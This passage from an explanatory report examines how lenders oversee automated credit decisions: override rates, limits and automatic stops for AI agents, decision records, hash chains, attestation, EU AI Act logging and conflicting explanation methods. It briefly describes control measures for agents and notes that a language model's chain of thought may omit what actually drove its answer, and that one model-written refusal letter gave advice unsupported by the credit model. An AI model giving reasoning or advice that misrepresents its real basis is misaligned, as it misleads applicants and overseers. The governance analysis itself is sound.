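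None of this helps an officer who would be punished for disagreeing. The UK criteria require reviewers to have discretion and authority, but a manager can take both away by setting a target, as former naviHealth staff say happened to them. The KPMG partner wants reviewers to have clear authority to pause a decision, challenge it or pass it up, and wants firms to use figures on interventions to train staff, not to punish them. If an officer approves a borrower against the score and the borrower defaults, the lender should judge her by what was in the file at the time, not by the default. Reviewers probably need more time for a check as slow as comparing credit records, but more time won't stop them deferring to the system. In the experiment with tissue samples, time pressure didn't make harmful changes of mind more frequent.

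Finding good reviewers may become harder. Credit analysts learned by doing junior work and having it corrected, and firms often automate that work first. The KPMG partner proposes rotating staff through hands-on work and having trainees review cases alongside the AI. He reports no results, but the problem looks real for any lender that expects its officers to notice what a model has missed but hires only people who have never assessed a loan without one.

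### Why an override rate proves little

Managers like the override rate because the software can count it for them. But two officers can have the same rate and do very different work. Suppose each sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 50:

| Officer | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 30 | 20 | 40 |
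| Picks 50 files at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |

The second officer nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, but both officers would look equally diligent on a dashboard that shows a 5% override rate for each.

An override rate near zero is ambiguous too, since the officer may not be paying attention or the system may seldom be wrong. Setting a target makes the rate harder to interpret, because officers can meet it by choosing the overrides that are easiest to explain. The rate becomes informative when combined with the share of planted errors that officers catch, the share of agreements that an audit would reverse, and the share of overrides that a second reader supports. The lender should also compare officers who see similar files, and check whether they override refusals more often for men than for women.

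### Agents that chain many actions

A scoring model gives the officer one number to question, but a software agent may take dozens of steps before it gives her a result. The ICO defines an agent as a system built on a large language model that has tools, memory and an environment, and some autonomy in using them to complete a task. The definition comes from its October 2026 call for evidence, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). An agent may also set its own intermediate goals.

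Suppose the lender's agent takes 12 steps per application, such as finding the credit file, asking for bank statements and adding up the applicant's debts. That makes 1.2 million actions a year, and checking each one for ten seconds would take a person more than 3,300 hours. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, all 12 steps are right in 94.2% of cases (0.995¹²), so nearly 6% of applications contain at least one mistake. If the agent picked up the wrong woman's credit file at the first step, it could carry out the other 11 perfectly and give the officer a sound-looking recommendation to refuse Ms A.

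Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' conference on 30 June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ..." (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or pay for things on a customer's behalf, and she noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She did not say that banks could stop reviewing decisions about people.

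Breeden said in the speech that authorities must keep asking whether rules that apply to any technology remain sufficient, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech a little more strongly, as a signal that AI needs its own financial regulation, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough.

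Firms had raised the problem earlier, at three roundtables the Bank of England held for banks and insurers in late 2025. According to the Bank's summary, participants touched on how AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the behaviour of a whole system. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also run an AI Consortium of people from finance, technology and universities, which Breeden co-chairs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that it would be harder to keep a human in the loop as firms moved agents from the back office to market-facing work. At the June meeting, according to minutes published in August, members said that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not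 be practical in every context. Both sets of minutes state that these are members' views and not a guide to future policy. The views call for some caution because many members work for firms that would save money if regulators asked for less review, though the arithmetic supports them on the review of individual actions.

### Limits, stops and owners

If people can't approve each action, they can decide beforehand which actions the agent may take. Kasneci and Kasneci would separate proposing an action from authorising it. The model drafts a step, and separate software that the model cannot alter checks it against a policy before anything happens. Low-risk actions go through automatically, medium-risk ones need a person to confirm them with the evidence on screen, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Consortium members discussed a similar separation, called "execution boundaries",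 and thought the techniques for building such guardrails were increasingly well established.

The lender's agent might be allowed to request documents but not to refuse anyone whose identity only partly matches the credit file. That rule would have stopped Ms A's refusal without anyone reading the other 11 steps. But such rules can only prevent harm that somebody foresaw, and an agent can do a lot of damage through many small permitted actions. If it can cut a customer's credit limit by £100 without approval, it also needs a cap on the total.

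An automatic stop suspends the system when a measurement goes outside its normal range. If the lender usually refuses 20% of applicants, a batch of 400 should contain about 80 refusals, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 8. A stop set at 104 refusals, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely go off by chance. If a software change pushed the refusal rate to 29%, a typical batch would have 116 refusals and trigger the stop. Forty mixed-up files spread over a year would not trigger it, because they would add too few refusals to any one batch.

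Breeden raised the possibility of similar stops for whole markets, to limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Consortium members saw a danger that a kill switch for one system might also block payments across the financial system. They also thought agents could act too fast for the usual chain of escalation. A stop therefore has to work without waiting for a manager, and somebody has to plan what happens after it. At the lender, applications should wait in a queue, because the stop would produce indefensible decisions if the software refused them all.

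A Consortium workshop proposed preparing for failures in four steps: identify the type of failure, work out which signals would reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and have a control ready to contain it. Members also favoured wargaming, in which staff simulate bad outcomes and unfamiliar inputs. For example, the lender could give its agent two applicants with the same name and see which credit file it picks.

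Someone has to be responsible for each AI agent's limits. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose, permissions and capabilities. The owner should be able to change the permissions and switch the agent off; otherwise the register will only record whom to blame. For lending, this again suggests that the owner should be the head of lending, with the IT department responsible for making the controls work.

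Using a supplier can make it harder to tell who is responsible. A controller is the organisation legally responsible for how and why personal data is used. Some developers have told the ICO that they are controllers only for building, maintaining and securing their products. The ICO replies that organisations should read "controller" broadly, and that decisions about permissions and access may make a company a controller. The lender and its supplier could therefore both be responsible, and the agent's autonomy does not excuse either of them.

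### What an organisation can do under both views

The ICO holds that spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. Its rule concerns significant decisions about people, and most of an agent's actions are not such decisions, so the rule need not conflict with Breeden's doubts about involving a human in every action. Of the 12 steps in a loan application, perhaps only the refusal is a significant decision. An officer could review 80 refusals a day and leave the other steps to software.

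However, she would have to see more than the last step. The ICO expects organisations to assess an agent's whole workflow, and warns that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful. It wants people involved at "critical moments". For the lender, those would include the choice of credit file, so the officer should see which file the agent chose and why it matched that file to Ms A.

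Alternatively, the lender can acknowledge that its refusals are automated. The ICO lets an organisation choose between putting meaningful human involvement into each decision and providing the Article 22C safeguards. A lender that provides the safeguards can still use samples, exceptions and stops as quality control, without claiming that they make every refusal a human decision. If a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as health data, the lender needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition together with a contract or legal authority. In the EU, the lender would still need an exception to the ban in Article 22.

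A British lender with limited staff might tell applicants that its refusals are automated and divide its officers' time like this, at half an hour per file:

| Work | Files a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Partial identity matches, before the letter goes out | 600 | 300 |
| Random sample of refusals | 1,000 | 500 |
| Requests for human review | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 |

This takes a tenth as long as reading every refusal properly. An officer would probably have opened Ms A's file before the lender refused her. If the bureau's record had included no date of birth or address, the software would have had nothing to flag, and she would have had to ask for a review herself.

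The rules for agents are still provisional. The ICO's call for evidence closed in November 2026, and Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects guidance in spring 2027. The statutory code on AI and automated decisions will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (Mondaq).

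## What must an audit trail record?

The lender can easily show Ms A that an employee approved her refusal. Its audit trail is a time-ordered log of what systems and users did. For her, it might contain four entries: the model returned a score at 10:40, officer 17 opened the application at 10:42, the officer approved the refusal thirty seconds later, and the system sent a letter at 15:10. All four entries are accurate, but they don't show whether the default was hers or what was on the officer's screen.

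For that, the lender needs a decision record, which brings together the evidence, the model's output, the human review, the applicable rule and the responsible owner for one decision. TechTarget, a trade publication, makes the same distinction but calls the fuller record a "decision trail". Its main example is recruitment, where software may interview a candidate, summarise the transcript and score the answers before a manager decides. A log can show that the manager rejected the candidate, but the employer also needs to know what the candidate said and what the summary left out.

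### Ms A's decision record

| Field | Ms A's entry | Challenge it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Income and rent from her application; one default from the credit bureau's report, which gives a different date of birth; copies attached | Were the facts about her correct? |
| Model and policy version | Personal-loan model 4.2, tested last year; lending policy 7, approved by the board | Had anyone approved and tested this system for this kind of loan? |
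| Score and cut-off | 14% chance of default; the lender refuses above 10% | Did the lender apply the same rule to her as to everyone else? |
| What the officer saw, and for how long | One-page summary, copy attached; open for 30 seconds; credit report not opened | Did a person really take part? |
| Action and reason | Refused, following the score; principal reason: a default on her credit file | Did the lender have this reason at the time, or find it later? |
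| Owner | Head of lending; officer 17 signed | Who had the authority, and who answers for the decision? |
| Notice sent | Refusal letter, 15:10 the same day, copy attached | What did the lender tell her, and when? |
| Appeal | Complaint received; a reviewer compared the dates of birth, removed the default and rescored her at 6%; loan offered | Could she get a mistake corrected? |

The lender has to store a copy of the summary and the credit report rather than a link to the live file. If the bureau corrects its report in June, anyone who follows the link in July will find no default and may conclude that the officer invented one. The thirty seconds is how long the page was open, so the officer can't have spent longer than that on it, and she may have spent some of that time on the phone.

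To check whether the lender treated similar cases alike, someone has to compare Ms A's record with those of other applicants, including the ones the lender approved. The table also doesn't show whether the reason the officer entered was the true one.

A lender needs most of these fields even if it can run the model again. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. Ms A's application will come out at 14% every time the lender replays it, because the other woman's default is still in the input. Solozobov proposes a record with six groups of fields: the context of the decision, its logic, its boundaries with other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and timing. Solozobov, an independent researcher, has assessed the scheme by analysis,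 without a trial in a working organisation. He concedes that the data can't show whether a human's override was substantive or ceremonial.

### Reviewability

Some of the evidence Ms A might need dates from before she applied. Her record names model 4.2 and says that the lender tested it, but somebody also has to keep the test results. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable if its owner keeps suitable records at every stage, so that an outsider can assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They divide the process into four stages, which at the lender would look like this:

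- **Commissioning** covers the definition of the problem, the assessment of likely harms, and procurement. The lender would keep the board paper that explains why it wanted a model and the contract with any supplier.
- **Model building** covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. The lender would record where its past loans came from, how it filled in missing incomes, and which kinds of accuracy and fairness it tested for.
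- **Decision-making** covers deployment, use and consequences. Ms A's decision record belongs here, along with the officers' training and instructions.
- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosures, including what the lender gave to whom and what it changed afterwards.

The idea comes from the way English judges review officials' decisions. A reviewer can do much the same without understanding how a model works internally. To check whether the lender considered irrelevant matters, she can look at the factors the developers chose, the data they trained the model on and the data entered for Ms A. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the judges' method of looking at the whole process, but they don't suggest that private companies should meet the legal standards for public bodies.

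Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because practice tends to drift from the manual. A lender's manual may tell officers to read the credit report before they sign. If the software records which documents each officer opens, a reviewer can find out if hardly anyone does. Often this sort of information is missing because the people who run the process didn't think to record it, not because anyone hid it. Cobbe and colleagues call this unwitting opacity.

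An audit trail shouldn't record everything, because a company can give a reviewer more material than they can read, deliberately or by accident. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will ask for them. Ms A probably needs two pages, while a regulator may want the test results for every version of the model.

The framework leaves the choice of records largely to the organisation under review, which is a weakness. A lender that does not want to know how long its officers spend on each file can decide that recording the time would be disproportionate. Cobbe and colleagues see a role for regulators in defining what reviewability means in practice, and they accept that records have limited effect unless someone has the power to act on them.

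### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, cover only part of Ms A's record. Article 12, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

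All three purposes concern how the system behaves over time. A log of version changes, error messages and shifts in the average score might well serve them even if it left out the page that Ms A's officer read. The aai-institute's technical guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record and that the choice depends on the risk assessment and the system's purpose.

Article 12 sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require a lender, for example, to log who checked a credit score.

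Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change either duty. Under Article 18, the provider must also keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The description of the model could therefore be kept for more than nine years after the log of Ms A's score is deleted.

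Six months is a short time to keep the log of a credit refusal. If an EU lender refuses someone in January, and she learns of the mixed-up default only when another lender refuses her in September, the first lender may already have deleted its log. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to assess it for 25 months, and applicants have up to five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulated financial institutions in the EU may have to keep logs for longer than six months, because both articles make the logs part of the records that financial services law already requires.

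A company can have a retention rule and still be unable to find its logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI system in question. It also warns against offering an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. The company should be able to name the reviewer and show what authority she had, what would make her intervene and where she could take a problem. The lender could test itself by picking a refusal from five months ago and timing how long it takes to produce the file.

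### Proving that nobody changed the record

A record doesn't help Ms A much if the lender can edit it without anyone noticing. Suppose that after her complaint a manager changes "30 seconds" to "12 minutes". Software engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

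In a hash chain, each hash covers a record together with the previous hash. If Ms A's refusal is record 40, then

h₄₀ = H(record 40, h₃₉)

h₄₁ = H(record 41, h₄₀)

Once the manager edits record 40, the record no longer produces the h₄₀ that was used to compute h₄₁. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the link to record 41 is broken.

The manager could cover this up by recalculating every later hash, which a computer can do quickly. The lender therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere he can't reach, perhaps by sending it to its outside auditors every night. Then the only records he can change undetected are those made since the last delivery.

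With a simple chain, checking that record 40 is part of the log an auditor has on file means recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that Ms A's record is among 100,000, the lender needs to produce only 17 other hashes, because 17 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 131,072 (2¹⁷) records.

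Neither method can show that record 40 was true when the lender wrote it. If the bureau sent the wrong woman's default, the chain will preserve that mistake like any other entry. It also can't reveal a decision that nobody entered. To find missing records, the lender needs an ordinary bookkeeping check. If it sent 20,000 refusal letters last year, it should have 20,000 decision records.

### What remote attestation adds

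A hash chain protects whatever the lender puts into it, including a false statement about which model produced the score. Remote attestation gives an outsider evidence of which model ran. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor that even the computer's operator can't look into. When the model starts, the processor hashes the program, the model and its settings, and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with a published list of approved versions. She also sends a random number for the processor to include in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

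Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs an audit system for agencies that fund research. An agency may want to hide its model and scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor proposals to the software. A rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the announced model to the proposal she sent. For each proposal, the system would produce a signed, time-stamped bundle containing the model's output, along with hashes of that output, the original file, the cleaned-up text, and the model with its rules. The agency would store the bundles in a log protected by a Merkle tree, and an appeal board could check everything in a bundle without seeing the model.

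An auditor could confirm that version 4.2 had scored Ms A, rather than an untested successor, while the lender kept its formula secret. This wouldn't have settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where CK wanted to know both whether the agency had applied its usual method and how it had used her data.

Bicakci acknowledges that a poor model running as approved will still produce poor results, all of them attested. Ms A's bundle would certify that the right model had processed the other woman's default. Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturer, and somebody independent should hold the list of approved versions, since an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design but no working system, and it doesn't measure how much the sealed processing would slow things down. The design also leaves human reviewers outside the sealed area, so attestation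 can't establish what Ms A's officer looked at.

### Evidence the lender doesn't have

If the lender buys its scores from a supplier, much of the evidence may be on the supplier's computers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep logs only if they are under its control. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on information and technical access, with an exception for most free and open-source tools. That agreement is meant to help the provider, and a lender that buys a finished system has to negotiate its own. Article 21 lets the authorities demand logs from the provider, but it doesn't give Ms A that right.

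Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant couldn't find out how software had calculated rent subsidies, because another company owned the software and claimed intellectual property in it. The German court in the SCHUFA case worried about the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to make sure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. At a minimum, the lender should get a copy of every input and output, the version number of the system that produced each score, and a promise of notice before the supplier withdraws a version.

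Correcting Ms A's refusal meant scoring her again with the version the lender had used. Once the supplier withdraws that version, nobody can tell whether her score would have been 6% or 11% without the default. The lender could ask the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring claims. Failing that, it could have the software calculate a few alternative scores at the time of the decision, such as her score without the default, and save them with the record.

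Some systems give different answers to the same question. A large language model usually chooses each word partly at random. If one wrote the officer's summary, running it again in June may produce a summary that mentions things the first left out. Zhang and Chu found that a change of hardware can shift results slightly even with the randomness switched off. The lender therefore can't recreate what the officer read and has to save it at the time.

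Agents make the evidence harder to collect because one agent may pass parts of a task to others that run on different companies' services. Solozobov rates four kinds of system by how many of his six groups of fields they can fill. Software that follows fixed rules fills five by design, and agents fill none. The ratings and the scale are his own, so they reflect where he expects trouble rather than measured results. The lender's 12-step agent should at least log how it chose the credit file.

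### How long to keep it

A lender can usually store its audit records easily. If each record and its attachments take up two megabytes, 100,000 of them take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. But that drive would hold the incomes, debts and rent of 100,000 people, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such collections can do serious harm if they leak and may attract the interest of the police or intelligence agencies. Data protection law requires an organisation to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends, so a lender can't keep everything indefinitely in case it proves useful.

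Deleting data can also make it impossible to test whether a system is fair. When South Wales Police used face recognition on crowds, it deleted the images of people who didn't match its watchlist. This protected their privacy but made it harder to find out whether the system misidentified some groups more often. The lender has the same problem with approved applicants. They are unlikely to complain, so the lender has little reason to keep their full files, but without some of their data nobody can check whether it refused applicants similar to those it approved.

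Solozobov's scheme has three levels of detail, which suggests a compromise. The lender could keep full records of refusals until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and less detailed records of approvals, with names removed where possible. It should restrict who can open either kind of record and log each time someone does.

### How staff respond to being recorded

Records also change the behaviour of the people they describe. Philip Agre used "capture" in 1993 to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) build on his work and argue that keeping records for accountability has a similar effect. They surveyed practitioners to see whether this happens. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave the full survey to 100 who said they had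 managed or worked with algorithmic systems. The 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

Of these, 87% said that their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand. The most common purpose was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%). Fewer said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance (47%) or to comply with the law (31%).

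More than half of respondents (58%) thought record-keeping had changed their organisation, nearly all of them for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade it, and one respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Another said people made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

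The survey doesn't establish how common any of this is among lenders. It relies on what one person in each organisation chose to report, the respondents came from an online panel, and Chappidi and colleagues didn't inspect any records. The story about the audit is a single anecdote. Still, the mixture of purposes could plausibly cause trouble. If the lender ranks its officers by how long they keep each file open, they will learn to leave files open without reading them. Ms A's record might then list four minutes instead of thirty seconds, and she would find it harder to show that nobody had read her file.

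A tamper-evident log would expose a mass change made before the audit and reversed afterwards, because it would retain both steps. It couldn't show whether an officer spent the recorded time reviewing a case or getting coffee. The lender would do better to judge officers by the share of planted errors they catch and use the timings only to investigate particular decisions.

### What a missing record costs

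Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't prove what its reviewers in Kraków had done. In other disputes, the person harmed has to prove that something went wrong, so an organisation with no records may be better off than one with good records. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, tries to remove that advantage in claims over defective products, and it expressly counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

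Under Europe's product liability rules, a court can order disclosure of evidence once the claimant has made a "plausible" case, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the purpose as giving injured people access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate.

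Under the Directive, a court also presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a patient's fracture and the bone heals badly. The patient shows that the tool plausibly malfunctioned, and the court orders its maker to hand over the logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. But as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains, the claimant still has the basic burden of proving a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. The presumption covers only the defect, so the patient must still prove that she was injured, and she may have to show that the bone would have healed properly if the tool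 had worked.

The disclosure rule also covers only evidence the defendant has. A manufacturer that never logged anything may have nothing to hand over, and it isn't clear that a court would treat this as a refusal. The patient could argue that the lack of logs made proof excessively difficult, but national courts have yet to settle when that argument succeeds.

None of this would help Ms A. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as a higher interest rate, or discrimination by itself. It also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, which doesn't normally include a lender that only uses a scoring system.

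She would have to rely on other laws that put the burden of proof on the organisation. The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's main principles, including accuracy. EU equality law can also shift the burden. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that staff couldn't tell why some earned more than others. The CJEU held that once the women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. A lender that refuses more women than men and can't reconstruct its decisions might also have to prove that it didn't discriminate.

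### When the record helps the challenger

A full record can count against the organisation that kept it. Ms A can use her right of access to request her personal data, which would include the bureau's report with the other woman's date of birth and probably much of the rest of her decision record. If she learns that the officer never opened the report, she has most of what she needs to show that the refusal was based on incorrect information and that no human was meaningfully involved. With only the four-line audit trail, she would have to get the report from the bureau herself and guess what the officer had done.

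A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lender to record less, and on financial grounds alone the advice could be right. If full records cost £1 per refusal, the lender spends £20,000 a year on them, twice what it would pay to settle five complaints at £2,000 each.

But the lender would also lose its best means of finding the other people with mixed-up files. If every record includes the name, date of birth and address on the credit report, the lender can search for partial matches. After three months of errors at the bureau, it would find about 150 at the rate assumed earlier of 600 a year, and an officer could check them in 75 hours. The search would miss the few mix-ups that left no mismatch. Without those details, the lender would have to review all 5,000 refusals, which would take 2,500 hours.

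The lender's worst choice would be to keep a full record and then destroy it when Ms A complains. A hash chain would reveal the deletion, and a court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the lender.

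## Can the record show why the system decided as it did?

Ms A's decision record contains a reason for her refusal, but she could mean three things when she asks why the lender refused her. She may want to know which facts about her pushed her score past the cut-off, which policy the lender applied, or what justifies a policy that counts those facts against anyone.

The cause of a decision is easy to find in a points-based scorecard but much harder in a complex model. The decision record identifies the policy, but the justification for that policy has to come from documents outside the case file and may not exist. Robodebt's officials could explain how the software had calculated a debt and which method it followed, but nothing justified the method.

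### Two true explanations of one refusal

Suppose that the other woman's default never reached Ms A's file, and that the lender scores applicants by adding up points. The maximum is 655 and the cut-off is 600. Ms A gets full marks on everything except two factors:

| Factor | Ms A | Her points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (how much of her credit limits she is using) | 85% | 15 | 60 | 45 |
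| Length of credit history | 18 months | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Her score is 655 − 45 − 30 = 580, so she misses the cut-off by 20 points. Lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the factors that took the most points off the applicant's score. Hers, ranked by points lost, are "credit utilisation" and then "length of credit history". The CFPB's commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but it sets no fixed number.

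If Ms A had been using 45% of her limits, the scorecard would have given her 40 points for utilisation instead of 15, and she would have passed with 605. If her utilisation had stayed at 85% but she had a four-year history, she would have earned 42 points for history instead of 20, and passed with 602. Her high utilisation and her short history are therefore both true reasons for the refusal, which depended on the two together. She would have passed with either penalty alone, scoring 610 with only the utilisation penalty and 625 with only the history penalty.

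The two explanations are useful for different things. Ms A can pay down a credit card in a few months, but she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. If the bureau has overlooked an old account, though, she needs to dispute the history.

Scorecards are easy to explain because the points for one factor don't depend on the others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe where the points come from. Each category of a factor gets a "weight of evidence":

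WoE = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in the category)

If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters use more than three-quarters of their credit limits, that category's weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. The developers then multiply this weight by a number fitted to past loans. On such a scorecard, using 85% of her limit lowers an applicant's score by the same amount whether she has a spotless fifteen-year file or a two-year file with recent missed payments.

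### When the factors interact

Newer credit models often combine hundreds of small decision trees, which lets the effect of utilisation depend on the rest of the file. Developers have two main ways to explain what such a model did. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, like the two changes on the scorecard. Feature attribution divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors.

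Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The calculation starts with an approved reference applicant, switches the factors one at a time to Ms A's values, and records how far each switch moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of this for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine it with an example measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. A short history and high utilisation add 4 when they occur together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Whichever of history and utilisation comes second in the order gets the whole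 4, so each averages 2:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and credit enquiries. If the applicant needs a reduction of 3.5 to be approved, correcting either of those factors would not get her the loan, but correcting either of the other two would. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, if the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

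Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail too. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful (to accurately reflect the model's behaviour) doesn't determine what the explanation claims. Regulation B requires the actual principal reasons but has no rule for dividing a joint effect between factors. The lender could avoid the problem in this example by listing all four factors.

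### How often explanations disagree

Like the reasons drawn from a simple scorecard, an attribution depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious missed payment and 53% credit utilisation. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, her missed payment contributed most to the gap. They then compared her with passing applicants who had payment records more like hers and an average utilisation of 27%. This time her borrowing on cards and credit lines contributed most, although her file and the model had not changed. The lender should therefore record the comparison group along with the reasons, and choose it before seeing which reasons it produces.

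Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that they put the factors in the same order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used credit data to compare SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Across the whole dataset, the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors, but LIME's top factor, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings wouldn't help, because the result would describe neither method's findings.

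Two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, even when the same method is used to explain both. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Disagreement was more common between different kinds of model, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. Both explanations may still be correct, since the models may use the facts differently. The lender only has to explain the model it used, but it shouldn't tell Ms A that "the data" made her utilisation the main reason when another model might have refused her mainly for her short history.

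Counterfactual explanations have their own weaknesses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses an applicant who is told to open a savings account and save 100 German marks. The advice is little use if a small change elsewhere in her file, such as working slightly longer hours, would make it wrong. The paper therefore argues that lenders should state how stable such an explanation is.

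A counterfactual can also expose a bad policy. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) searched for the smallest single change that would have reversed each refusal by a test model, and found an applicant who would have been approved if they had asked for a larger loan. This counterfactual accurately describes what the model does and gives a good reason to challenge the model.

A factor can lower an applicant's score without adding much evidence about her. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, instalment debt scored 0.68 by itself on a standard measure of how well a factor separates defaulters from other borrowers, but only 0.01 once the rest of the file was known. Missed payments and other signs of financial stress already provided most of the same information. A lender that knows which factor lowered a score therefore still has to justify using that factor.

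### Reasons written by a language model

A lender might use a language model only to write the refusal letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote such a letter from a set of SHAP values, giving the length of the loan as the main reason (48 months, against an average of about 18 for approved applicants). The letter reproduced the values, their direction and their order with 100% accuracy, but that only shows that the letter matches the attribution. The letter also recommended a loan of about 18 months as the most effective way to improve the applicant's chances, which nobody can know without rerunning the credit model.

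The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision itself. Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are also generated text, and they may leave out something that changed the result, even though they look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

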